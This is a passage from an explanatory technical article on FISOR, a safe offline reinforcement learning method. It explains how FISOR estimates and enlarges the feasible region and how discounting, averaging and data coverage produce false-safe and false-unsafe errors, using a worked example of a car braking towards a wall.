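# Enlarging the safe region before optimising the policy in offline reinforcement learning, and how errors in that region limit safety

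## Offline learning, hard safety constraints and the feasible region

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system from a fixed collection of past recordings, without trying anything out on the system itself. This appeals most where trial and error is dangerous, as with cars, industrial plant or medical treatment. In such settings, the controller usually also has to obey a rule that no gain in performance can justify breaking; for example, a car must never hit a wall. One family of methods handles these rules in two stages. The first stage uses the recordings to estimate the feasible region, which is the set of situations from which the controller can still avoid every future violation, and makes that estimate as large as the data support. The second stage looks for the best-performing controller inside the estimated region. The leading example is FISOR (Feasibility-guided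 Safe Offline RL), from 2024. Finite data never determine the region exactly, so the safety of the result depends on how large the errors are and where they fall.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning describes a system by its state, s, which for a car might be its position and speed. At each time step the controller chooses an action, a, the system moves to a next state, s′, and a reward function assigns the step a number, r. The controller picks actions using a policy, π, which gives each state a probability distribution over actions. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor, γ, just below 1 normally makes later rewards count slightly less.

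Most algorithms work through value functions. The state value V(s) is the total reward to expect from s onwards, and the action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action is fixed at a. Under the best policy, these values obey a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), averaged over the possible next states.

Training pushes a neural network's output for the left-hand side towards the right-hand side, which the algorithm computes from the network's own current estimates.

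Ordinary, online reinforcement learning alternates between acting and learning, and the offline version removes the acting. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define the offline problem in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as finding the best possible policy using only a fixed set of transitions (s, a, r, s′) produced by some behaviour policy. That behaviour policy is often unknown, and may be a human driver, an older controller or a mixture of several.

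The "max over a′" above causes a problem because it runs over every possible action, including actions that nobody took in or near s′. The network estimates values for those actions too, but the data don't constrain the estimates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error. Some of the estimates are too high, the maximum selects them, and the recursion carries the inflated values back to earlier states. An online learner would eventually try the overrated action, get a lower return than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't collect the data needed to do this.

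In one of their experiments, two copies of the same algorithm learned to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot from the same stream of data, but only one copy chose the actions that produced the stream. The other copy did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the offline learner received a million transitions from an expert controller, but it soon drifted towards non-expert actions whose values it had overestimated, and failed to learn the task. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still gives the spread of extrapolated values through Bellman updates as the reason for keeping a learned policy close to the data.

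A learned policy can depart from the dataset in the states it visits as well as in the actions it takes. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a policy that imitates perfect demonstrations and errs at a rate ε on states in the dataset. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to states outside the dataset, where more mistakes follow. If the learner could also collect correct labels for the states it visits, the bound would grow only with Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, those terms are 10 and 0.1. The same shift can make any learned estimate of safety unreliable, since the policy can reach states outside the estimate's training data.

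### Soft and hard constraints

To express safety, designers add a cost, c, which is positive when a state breaks the rule and zero otherwise. The most common formulation then puts a limit l on the expected total:

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total (discounted) cost ≤ l.

This is a soft constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes its popularity to the fact that total cost has the same mathematical form as total reward, so the same learning methods handle both. But a limit on average cost permits violations. Suppose a policy has no violations in nineteen episodes, then spends 100 time steps in violation during the twentieth. With a cost of 1 per violating step and no discounting, its average cost is 5 per episode, which is within a limit of 10. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) points out that even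 an optimal policy can produce individual trajectories that break the rule.

A limit on the total makes sense for something that accumulates, such as energy use. To avoid collisions, however, a car has to keep its distance at every moment. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a good average distance over a journey is worthless if the car crashes at a single time step. They also note that somebody has to choose the limit l by hand, and that a suitable value differs between tasks.

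A hard constraint must hold at every step of the trajectory, not only on average. It requires h(s_t) ≤ 0 for every step t, where the constraint violation function h(s) is zero or below when the state s is acceptable and positive when it is not.

Keeping the soft formulation and setting l to zero would, in principle, give the same result, because costs are never negative and a total of zero therefore means no violations. But a neural network with even slight approximation error will hardly ever output exactly zero, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, the paper that introduced FISOR. Almost every state then looks unsafe unless someone adds a tolerance (their illustration uses 0.001), which is another number to choose by hand. A quantity that takes both signs is easier to work with, since a small error changes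 a state's classification only near the boundary.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that a continuous violation function h is unavailable in most practical applications, where the data may record only whether each step violated the constraint. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) follows Zheng and colleagues in setting h to −1 on steps without cost and to 25 on steps with cost. These values have the correct sign but don't show how near a step is to a violation.

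### The feasible region and its value function

From some states, no policy can satisfy a hard constraint, a problem that a soft constraint can hide. Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish states that are safe now, where h(s) ≤ 0, from states in the feasible region, from which at least one policy avoids every future violation.

Control theorists generally call the feasible region the "safe set". But Yu and colleagues, and more recently Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, reserve that term for the larger set of states that satisfy the rule at the current instant.

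A single function describes the region. For a given policy π, let V_h^π(s) be the largest value that h reaches at any time along the trajectory from s. One bad moment is enough to make it positive, however good the rest of the trajectory. The feasibility value is the best that any policy can achieve on this measure:

V_h(s) = min over policies π of [ max over times t ≥ 0 of h(s_t) ], starting from s.

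If V_h(s) ≤ 0, some policy keeps h at or below zero forever, and s is feasible. If V_h(s) > 0, every policy eventually violates the constraint. The action version, Q_h(s, a), fixes the first action at a and follows the safest policy afterwards, so it separates the actions that preserve feasibility from those that lose it.

A state is feasible if some policy is safe from it, but the policy in use may still be unsafe there. Each policy π has its own feasible region, the states where V_h^π(s) ≤ 0, which always lies inside the largest feasible region and may be much smaller. Even if we knew the largest region exactly, we would still need to find a policy that stays in it.

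The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as a zero-sum game in which a controller steers the system away from failure and a disturbance, such as wind, pushes it towards failure. Yu and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics and leave the disturbance out of their definition. The classical method solves a partial differential equation on a grid of states. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This rules the method out for most robots.

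Reinforcement learning offers a way round the grid, because V_h has a recursion of its own. The worst violation from now on is either the present one or the worst still to come:

V_h(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V_h(s′) }.

Unfortunately this equation does not determine V_h uniquely. Give every state the same value, larger than h ever gets, and both sides agree, although the answer is useless. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, dealt with this by bringing in a discount factor:

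V_h(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), min over a of V_h(s′) }.

Now the present value of h always has some weight, and the constant solution fails. The right-hand side is now a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the gap between any two candidate functions, so repeated updates converge to a single answer from any starting point. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against analytic and numerical solutions, then scaled the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

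This yields the safest possible policy, which is seldom the one people want, since a robot arm that always takes the safest action may never pick anything up. From feasible states, Yu and colleagues' method instead maximises reward subject to V_h^π(s) ≤ 0. From infeasible states, where a violation is inevitable, it minimises the worst violation. The safest action is necessary only at the boundary of the feasible region, so a larger region, if correct, leaves more room to earn reward.

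Their method learns online, updating the policy, the values and the weight on the constraint together. Zheng and colleagues regard that coupling as a source of severe instability, and FISOR avoids it by learning the region from the dataset before it extracts a policy. Working offline brings back the problem of unseen actions, but the error runs in the opposite direction from reward learning, where taking a maximum over actions picks up estimates that are too high. The recursion for V_h takes a minimum, so it picks up estimates that are too low, which Keswani and colleagues say leads to underestimation of the hazard. Uncorrected extrapolation error therefore tends to make dangerous states look safe.

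### A car approaching a wall

A car shows the difference between safe now and feasible with very little algebra. Suppose it can brake at up to 5 m/s² and is heading for a wall at 10 m/s. Full braking stops it in 2 seconds, over 10 metres. At a general speed v the stopping distance is v²/(2 × 5), so the feasible region consists of all states whose distance d to the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/10.

With h = −d, the car breaks the rule once it passes the wall's position. The safest policy is to brake fully at once, which gives V_h = v²/10 − d while the car is moving towards the wall. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses the same region in general form, v² ≤ 2 × (maximum deceleration) × d, and Yang and colleagues work through the case of 10 m/s² braking.

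Now suppose the car is 8 metres from the wall, still travelling at 10 m/s. It is safe at this instant, since h is −8, and the cost so far is zero. But V_h is 10 − 8 = +2, so the car is already infeasible. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s.

At 12 metres and the same speed, V_h is −2 and the car is feasible. The controller chooses an action every half second. If it brakes fully, the value stays at −2. If it coasts, the car ends up 7 metres away at 10 m/s, with a value of +3. Coasting therefore has a Q_h of +3 in a state whose V_h is −2, and it takes the car from a feasible state to an infeasible one.

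Even in this example, the exact boundary depends on modelling details. Yang and colleagues simulate their car in steps of 0.1 seconds and move it, during each step, at the speed it had when the step began, so a car with 5 m/s² brakes needs 10.5 metres to stop from 10 m/s. The textbook formula gives 10 metres and would wrongly class distances between 10 and 10.5 metres as safe. Because the correct boundary is known precisely, the braking task is a good test for learned estimates. Hao and colleagues found that the boundary their online method learned followed the reference boundary over most of the state space.

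A learned region can be wrong in two directions. A false-safe error classes an infeasible state or action as feasible. For example, a learned boundary of v²/14 would be correct if the brakes could slow the car at 7 m/s². At 10 m/s, this boundary lies 7.1 metres from the wall, so every position between 7.1 and 10 metres is a false-safe error, including the car's position at 8 metres. A policy that maximises reward up to the learned boundary will drive through that strip at full speed, brake at 7.1 metres and hit the wall at about 5.3 m/s.

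A false-unsafe error classes a feasible state or action as infeasible. If the learned boundary is v²/6, which corresponds to braking at only 3 m/s², it lies 16.7 metres from the wall, and the car at 12 metres is classed as infeasible although it can still stop. A policy that switches to damage limitation at that boundary brakes hard and stops 6.7 metres short of the wall, which wastes time but hurts nobody.

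Offline data can produce either mistake. Recordings of cautious drivers who never brake harder than 3 m/s² don't show whether the car can brake harder, so an estimate that stays strictly within the data gives the v²/6 boundary. A network that extrapolates to harder braking may predict 7 m/s² as easily as 5. The percentage of states classified correctly is a poor guide to safety on its own, because a few false-safe states on the route that the reward favours can do more harm than a wide false-unsafe margin along the whole boundary.

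In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) compare FISOR with their own method, which also passes each action through a safety filter, a run-time check that alters actions when a safety condition would fail. They list FISOR among the methods that rely on soft constraints, although Zheng and colleagues formulate it with a hard one. In their simulated vehicle task, 95.78% of FISOR's episodes were free of violations, against 98.28% for V-OCBF. Tayal and colleagues attribute FISOR's lower safety rate to learning errors in the feasible region, combined with the lack of a filter to catch their effects. Whether they are right depends on how much of the gap comes from false-safe errors in the region, and on whether a filter that itself relies on a learned estimate can correct them.

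## How FISOR estimates and enlarges the feasible region before optimising reward

Zheng and colleagues train each of FISOR's three parts with its own supervised objective. The first part estimates the worst future violation, which determines the feasible region. The second estimates future reward. The third is a policy that imitates the recorded actions, giving most weight to the best ones according to the two sets of estimates. Training the policy doesn't change the region, so any error in the region carries over to the policy. The likelihood and direction of such errors depend on how FISOR estimates the region.

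### Why zero cost is a poor test

A hard constraint can require that V_c(s), the expected total discounted cost from state s, equals zero. Because of approximation error, a neural network's estimate of V_c(s) will almost never be exactly zero, so checking the constraint requires a tolerance.

A tolerance of, say, 0.01 also allows some real violations. Zheng and colleagues normally define the cost of a state as the size of its violation, max(h, 0). If h is in metres, a vehicle that clips an obstacle by 5 millimetres for one time step adds at most 0.005 to the total, which is within the tolerance. Discounting also shrinks the contribution of distant violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation with a cost of 1 adds less than 0.01 if it is at least 460 steps ahead.

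The feasibility value V_h can be positive or negative and needs no tolerance. For the car approaching a wall, an error of 0.01 in V_h moves the boundary of the feasible region by only one centimetre.

### Learning the worst violation from recorded transitions

FISOR learns the action value Q_h by moving its estimate for each recorded transition (s, a, s′) towards a target:

target for Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), V_h(s′) }, with γ = 0.99.

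This is the action version of the discounted recursion that Fisac and colleagues introduced. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls their discounting an ad hoc insertion.

The benchmark datasets record costs but no violation function, so h is −1 at steps without cost and M = 25 at steps with cost. If the state is already in violation, the recursion gives a target of 25 for any action, because the maximum includes h(s). If the state is acceptable but the action leads directly into a violation, the target is −0.01 + 0.99 × 25, or 24.74. If the action leads to a state from which no violation follows, the target is −1. Most action values close to a violation should therefore be near −1 or 25.

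The exact recursion also sets V_h(s′) to the minimum of Q_h(s′, a′) over all actions a′. In offline learning, this minimum favours unseen actions whose hazards Q_h underestimates. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which applies the same recursion to recordings of extreme driving, calls this an optimistic bias. One remedy is to take the minimum only over actions that the behaviour policy might have chosen in s′, but that requires a model of the behaviour policy, which would introduce its own errors.

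Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, estimate the value of the best action supported by the data without modelling the behaviour policy or evaluating any unseen action. Their method concerns reward, so it looks for a maximum, which it approximates with a statistic called an expectile. Fitting a number to a set of values by ordinary squared error gives their average. If errors on one side count more than errors on the other, the fitted number moves towards one end of the set, and this number is the expectile.

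FISOR reverses the direction, so that the estimate moves towards the minimum. It fits V_h(s) to the Q_h values of the recorded actions with this loss:

L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)| · u², where u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s).

The term 1(u > 0) equals 1 when u is positive and 0 otherwise. A recorded action's squared error gets the weight τ when its Q_h is below the current V_h, and 1 − τ when its Q_h is above. Zheng and colleagues set the expectile parameter τ to 0.9, which gives values below V_h nine times the weight of values above it.

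FISOR learns V_h separately from Q_h. An ordinary squared error averages Q_h over the outcomes of each action, so the asymmetric loss used to fit V_h compares only actions. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid applying the asymmetric loss directly to the targets because a target depends on chance as well as the chosen action, and an asymmetric fit would favour lucky outcomes. In a safety problem, a reckless action that happened to end well once would make its state look feasible.

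FISOR also trains two copies of Q_h and uses the larger estimate, which makes it less likely to underestimate danger. Keswani and colleagues adopt almost all of this stage in their method, FOCAL, including the values −1 and 25, the paired networks and the reversed expectile, but change what follows it.

### What "enlarging" the region means

At τ = 0.5, the loss weights both sides equally, so V_h becomes the average of Q_h over the recorded actions and measures how safely the behaviour policy acted. Tayal and colleagues point out that this estimate ignores better actions that were available and makes the safe set too small. Like FISOR, their method, V-OCBF, uses an expectile to avoid this. The two methods may still produce different regions, because the result also depends on τ and on how the violation function grades danger. V-OCBF starts from a continuous safety function, whereas FISOR's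 benchmark version has only the values −1 and 25.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that their reward estimate never falls as τ rises, and that an expectile approaches the largest supported value as τ approaches 1. The same reasoning works in reverse for V_h, because a lower value at the next state can never raise a target. Raising τ therefore lowers V_h or leaves it unchanged, which can add states to the region V_h ≤ 0 but never remove them. "Enlarging" refers to this growth, which starts close to the region that the behaviour policy kept safe and moves towards the largest region that the recorded actions support.

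Changing τ reweights the same recordings without collecting new data. If no driver in the data braked harder than 3 m/s², the learner cannot determine what harder braking would do at any value of τ, and the best supported boundary stays at v²/6. If a few drivers did brake at 5 m/s², a high enough τ can move the boundary to v²/10. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* describes the limit of large τ both as the minimum over the data and as the true reachability value, which agree only if the data contain the safest action.

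The region can still include states outside the trips that ended safely. Suppose one driver brakes hard from far away, then releases the brake and hits the wall. A second driver passes through the state where the first one released the brake, and stops in time. No recorded trip from the first driver's starting point ended safely, but the recursion joins the early part of the first trip to the later part of the second, so the starting point becomes feasible.

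How many safe actions does a state need before FISOR counts it as feasible? The loss gives an answer. Take a state where a share p of the recorded actions has Q_h = −1 and the rest has Q_h = M. If V_h at this state is v, the average loss is

p · τ · (v + 1)² + (1 − p) · (1 − τ) · (M − v)².

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives

v = [ (1 − p)(1 − τ)M − pτ ] / [ (1 − p)(1 − τ) + pτ ].

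The denominator is positive, so v is zero or below exactly when pτ ≥ (1 − p)(1 − τ)M. Solving for p gives the smallest share of safe actions that makes the state feasible:

p ≥ (1 − τ)M / [ (1 − τ)M + τ ].

| τ | V_h if half the actions are safe (M = 25) | Smallest safe share, M = 25 | Smallest safe share, M = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 96% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 74% | 10% |
| 0.99 | −0.74 | 20% | 1% |

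A formula from another method confirms the result. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) codes a safe outcome as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, and derives the expectile τp / [τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p)]. On that scale, FISOR's zero lies at 25/26, or about 0.962. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.735, the formula also gives about 0.962.

With the published settings, nearly three quarters of the recorded actions at a state must be safe for FISOR to count the state as feasible, whereas the ideal test requires only one safe supported action. The threshold is this high because the large penalty, M = 25, raises V_h, although τ = 0.9 lowers it. Zheng and colleagues chose M using the average predicted V_h, which they can check without running the policy, because they found that FISOR worked best when this average was near zero. In separate imitation experiments they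 set M to 1, and one safe action in ten is then enough at the same τ.

With a graded violation function, a state can be feasible when fewer of the drivers braked. In the earlier example, the car was 12 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and Q_h was −2 for braking and +3 for coasting. With these values, the state is feasible at τ = 0.9 if only 14% of the drivers braked. At τ = 0.5, 60% of them would have to brake.

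The calculation simplifies in two ways. First, a dataset of continuous measurements hardly ever contains the same state twice, so p is in practice the share of safe actions among states that the network treats as similar. Second, the calculation assumes that every unsafe action has the full value of 25. Suppose half of the actions at some state are safe, so that V_h is 1.6 and FISOR wrongly treats the state as infeasible. An action that leads there from an acceptable state gets a target of about 1.57 instead of 25. If the other actions at the earlier state have a Q_h of −1, they need to make up only 15% of the actions there for FISOR to treat that state as feasible. The error therefore shrinks as the recursion carries it back to earlier states.

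If the action values are correct, the expectile also errs in only one direction, because V_h can't fall below the lowest Q_h among the recorded actions. Setting τ too low therefore produces only false-unsafe errors, which shrink the region. Zheng and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in their small navigation task. False-safe errors have to come from wrong action values or from states that the data barely cover.

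### Reward inside the region, least violation outside

Once FISOR has fixed the feasible region, it uses the split objective of Yu and colleagues, which maximises reward at feasible states and minimises constraint violation at infeasible ones. It adds a limit on how far the policy may depart from the behaviour policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

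Written this way, the problem still involves the reward and safety of the policy under training, so policy and values would have to change together. Zheng and colleagues replace those quantities with fixed ones. The reward advantage A_r(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s) measures how much better an action is than the estimated best for that state, and A_h(s, a) = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s) does the same for violations. The two goals become:

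- where V_h(s) ≤ 0, maximise the policy's average A_r, using only actions with Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0;
- where V_h(s) > 0, minimise the policy's average A_h.

Restricting the policy to actions with Q_h ≤ 0 is enough for safety if Q_h is correct and the system is deterministic. Each such action leads to a state from which some policy avoids all violations. At least one action there also has Q_h ≤ 0, and the policy must again choose among such actions, so the same argument applies at every later step. The argument fails if the policy reaches a state where Q_h is wrong, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it needs data covering the states the policy visits.

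FISOR learns Q_r and V_r by Kostrikov and colleagues' original method, again with τ = 0.9. This stage ignores safety, so an action's reward value may include later rewards that the policy could get only by an unsafe route. The restriction should stop the policy from taking that route when it gets there, but the inflated value can still draw the policy towards the edge of the region, where a false-safe error matters most. Wang and Zhang mention another method that keeps unsafe transitions from contributing to reward values, but FISOR has no such step.

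The best policy under these goals has a simple form. Maximising an average advantage under a limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence always gives the behaviour policy multiplied by an exponential of the advantage. Zheng and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies this to both kinds of state:

π*(a | s) is proportional to π_β(a | s) · w(s, a),

where π_β is the behaviour policy and the weight w(s, a) is

- exp(α₁ · A_r(s, a)) at a feasible state if Q_h(s, a) ≤ 0;
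- zero at a feasible state if Q_h(s, a) > 0;
- exp(−α₂ · A_h(s, a)) at an infeasible state.

The constants α₁ = 3 and α₂ = 5 set how strongly the policy favours better actions. At a feasible state, a safe action with a reward advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 4.5, and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.22. This makes the first about twenty times as likely as the second, relative to how often each occurs in the data. An unsafe action there gets a weight of zero, however high its reward. FISOR caps the exponentials at 100 for feasible states and 150 for infeasible ones.

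These weights also determine the effect of a false-unsafe error. In the earlier example, where half of the recorded actions in a state are safe and V_h is 1.6, FISOR wrongly treats the state as infeasible and ignores reward there. A safe action has A_h = −1 − 1.6 = −2.6, and its exponential weight, e¹³, is capped at 150. An unsafe action has A_h = 23.4 and a weight of practically zero. The policy therefore imitates only the safe actions, as it would under the correct classification, but it doesn't favour the more rewarding ones among them. The error lowers reward but does not make the policy less safe, provided that Q_h still separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

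A false-safe error in Q_h is worse because it gives a dangerous action a weight of exp(α₁ · A_r) instead of zero, and that weight is large when the action has a high reward advantage.

Keswani and colleagues object to the exponential weights because errors in the advantage enter the exponent. At a feasible state, overestimating the advantage by 0.5 multiplies an action's weight by about 4.5. At an infeasible state, underestimating an action's hazard by 0.5 multiplies its weight by about 12. They prove that the variance of such an update grows exponentially with the error, while the variance of their own update grows only in proportion to the variance of the error. The caps limit the damage, but all actions that reach the cap get the same weight. With α₂ = 5, an action reaches the cap of 150 once its Q_h is about 1 below V_h.

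### From weights to actions

The weights apply to recorded actions, but a controller has to produce actions in states that are not in the dataset, so FISOR trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded action, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action and the state. To generate an action, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in five steps.

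Diffusion models suit recorded behaviour that includes several distinct options. If half of the drivers in a dataset pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs a single bell curve of steering angles may centre it on the obstacle. A diffusion model can represent both options while excluding the angles between them. The desired policy also changes abruptly from seeking reward to limiting damage at the boundary of the feasible region, and this change is hard to represent with a simple distribution.

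To obtain the weighted policy instead of plain imitation, FISOR multiplies each training error by the action's weight:

loss = average of w(s, a) · (true noise − predicted noise)².

A weight of 4 has the same effect as four copies of that action in the dataset. The network therefore learns the distribution of a reweighted dataset, and Zheng and colleagues prove that this distribution is the policy π* if the fit is perfect. Diffusion models usually need a second network, which scores actions at every noise level, to steer them towards desirable outputs, but multiplying by w makes this second network unnecessary.

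A weight of zero removes an action from training but doesn't teach the network to avoid it. The fit is also never perfect, so the model may still generate unsafe actions near the safe ones it imitates. At run time, FISOR therefore draws N = 16 candidate actions from the policy at each step and executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

Unlike a safety filter, this selection cannot reject every candidate. If all sixteen have a positive Q_h, FISOR executes the one with the lowest value, because it has no fallback action. The selection also minimises Q_h over generated actions, which may differ from every recorded action. FISOR avoided this minimisation while learning the region, because it favours actions whose hazard the network underestimates. The minimisation does less damage at run time, because the candidates come from a policy that stays near the data and the errors don't feed back into the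 learned values. But the selection uses the same Q_h that shaped the policy, so a false-safe error in Q_h affects both.

Reward influences the executed action only through the candidates that the policy proposes, not through the choice among them. Well inside the region, FISOR therefore gives up some of the freedom that a larger region was supposed to provide. With h at −1 or 25, choosing the lowest Q_h may not even improve safety there, because every candidate that leads to no violation has a true Q_h of −1 and small approximation errors determine which one is chosen. FOCAL instead discards candidates with a positive Q_h and executes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it executes the candidate with the lowest Q_h.

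FISOR's diffusion model is also slow. In tests by Keswani and colleagues, 1,000 steps of a simulated walking task took about 18 seconds with FISOR and 1.43 seconds with FOCAL, which generates each action in a single pass.

### Why the stages are separate

Yu and colleagues' online method trains its values and policy together with a multiplier λ(s), which sets how heavily a violation counts against reward at each state. The multiplier rises where the policy looks unsafe and falls where it looks safe. The policy can never look safe at infeasible states, so λ(s) would grow without limit there if Yu and colleagues did not cap it.

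Yu and colleagues prove convergence only when the values update fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Their proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, and it guarantees only a locally optimal policy. They concede that these conditions are idealised. They also report more violations early in training, because their learner explores the boundary of the feasible region. An online learner can use these violations to correct its values, because it observes what happens when it crosses the boundary.

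An offline learner has no such correction. If Q_h is too low for some unseen action, a policy that minimises violations moves towards that action. The safety values are then computed for a policy that takes it, so the constraint appears to hold. The multiplier falls, reward gets more weight, and the policy moves further from the data. Zheng and colleagues describe the general problem as small approximation errors compounding across the coupled parts.

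FISOR avoids the loop because no policy appears in the losses for Q_h, V_h, Q_r or V_r. All four functions learn from recorded transitions, and the policy then learns by a form of imitation with fixed weights. Each stage is an ordinary regression problem, with no multiplier or trade-off between reward and safety to tune. A million training steps take about 45 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

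To test coupling offline, Zheng and colleagues adapted Yu and colleagues' method to fixed datasets, adding a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions and tuning the settings carefully. They measured normalised cost, which is an episode's total cost divided by a limit they set at 5, so values up to 1 count as safe. Over eight simulated robot tasks, the adapted method's normalised cost averaged 17.13, against 0.10 for FISOR. Over nine driving tasks it averaged only 0.27, but the method's average reward was slightly below that of the worst recorded trajectory. This contrast between the two groups of tasks fits the account of instability. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling, because the adapted method also lacks FISOR's diffusion policy and its value updates evaluate the policy's own actions, which may be absent from the data.

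The feasible region is fixed after the first stage, so later training neither corrects nor reveals its errors. If the first stage wrongly classifies an unsafe state as feasible, the policy stage optimises reward there as it would in any other feasible state.

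## Theory: where errors in the region and the policy come from

FISOR's safety claim depends on a lemma by Zheng and colleagues that a policy starting from a feasible state stays safe if it takes only actions with an exact Q_h of zero or below. FISOR cannot meet this condition exactly, for five reasons. Its values solve a discounted equation, and they average over chance outcomes. The dataset covers only some of the states the policy may visit. Training fits each value to other learned values, which may be wrong. Finally, the policy only approximates the one that the values define.

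### Discounting hides distant violations

The discount factor γ gives the recursion for V_h a single solution, but it also changes that solution. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, the sign of the solution identifies the true safe set only as γ approaches 1. FISOR uses γ = 0.99.

A short calculation gives the size of the error. Take a state from which a violation is inevitable and occurs n steps later. With h at −1 or M, the violating state has the value M, and the update for each earlier state is

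V_h(s) = −(1 − γ) + γ · V_h(s′).

Adding 1 to both sides gives V_h(s) + 1 = γ · [V_h(s′) + 1]. Each step back from the violation therefore multiplies V_h + 1 by γ, and n steps back the value is

V_h = (M + 1)γⁿ − 1.

Without discounting, the value would be M at any distance, but discounting makes it fall towards −1 as the distance grows. It turns negative once n exceeds ln(M + 1) / (−ln γ). For M = 25, the value is +0.002 at 324 steps and −0.008 at 325. For M = 1, the setting in Zheng and colleagues' imitation experiments, it is +0.010 at 68 steps and −0.0003 at 69. Beyond these distances FISOR classes a doomed state as feasible, a false-safe error that occurs even with unlimited data and a perfect network.

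Reading γ as the probability that an episode continues at each step explains the result. If each step has a 1% chance of ending the episode, only 3.8% of episodes last 325 steps, so the value is 0.038 × 25 − 0.962 × 1, which is just below zero.

This error hardly matters for many systems. At ten decisions per second, 325 steps is over half a minute, and a car with working brakes can always avoid a crash that far ahead. A heavy ship or an overheating reactor might not be able to avoid an accident that far ahead. Extending the horizon to 1,000 steps would require a γ of about 0.9967, or an M of about 23,000 at the present γ. With an M that large, FISOR would count a state as feasible only if 99.96% of the recorded actions there were safe, so fixing the false-safe error this way would create many false-unsafe ones.

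Discounting affects a graded violation function more than the two-valued one. Suppose the car approaching the wall at 10 m/s makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and h is minus its distance to the wall. The discounted value is a weighted average that includes the car's early positions, which are further from the wall than its final one. Over the 20 steps of full braking, this puts the zero of V_h at 9.3 metres instead of 10, and a car that starts braking at 9.3 metres hits the wall at about 2.6 m/s. If h is −1 or 25 instead, the same state has a V_h of about 21, because the crash is only 15 steps away, and FISOR's recursion correctly classes it as unsafe.

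Other formulas avoid the error. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) multiply each future value of the safety function by a discount that depends on when it occurs, and do not mix in the present value. A positive discount can't change a sign, so a violation at any distance keeps the value positive. They prove that repeated updates still converge to a single solution. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) similarly proves that every discount rate gives the same set for tasks in which a system must reach a target without breaking a rule. *Contract2Reach* (2026) drops the discount and obtains convergence from the way it divides the continuous equation into steps. FISOR's limited horizon therefore comes from its particular formula rather than from discounting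 itself.

Even a value with the correct sign may be too close to zero to learn. In El-Hajj and colleagues' form, a violation of size 25 that is 1,000 steps ahead has a value of 25 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.001. Wang and Zhang object that when margins are this small, fitting errors can easily change the classification.

### Averaging over chance hides small risks

FISOR fits Q_h by ordinary squared error, so when an action can have several outcomes, Q_h estimates their average. Under a hard constraint, an action that sometimes causes a crash is unsafe, however rare the crash, but the average over its outcomes can still be below zero.

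Consider first a single gamble. An action causes a violation with probability q and otherwise leads to a state from which no violation follows. Its value is

Q_h = −(1 − γ) + γ · [qM − (1 − q)] = γ(M + 1)q − 1.

This is zero or below whenever q ≤ 1 / [γ(M + 1)]. FISOR therefore accepts up to a 3.9% chance of a crash when M = 25, and up to just over 50% when M = 1.

A risk that recurs at every step has to be smaller to pass, because the recursion counts the later gambles too. Let ρ be the probability of a violation at each step, whatever the controller does, and let v be the value of any state where no violation has yet occurred. Then

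v = −(1 − γ) + γ · [ρM + (1 − ρ)v],

and solving for v gives

v = [γρM − (1 − γ)] / [1 − γ(1 − ρ)].

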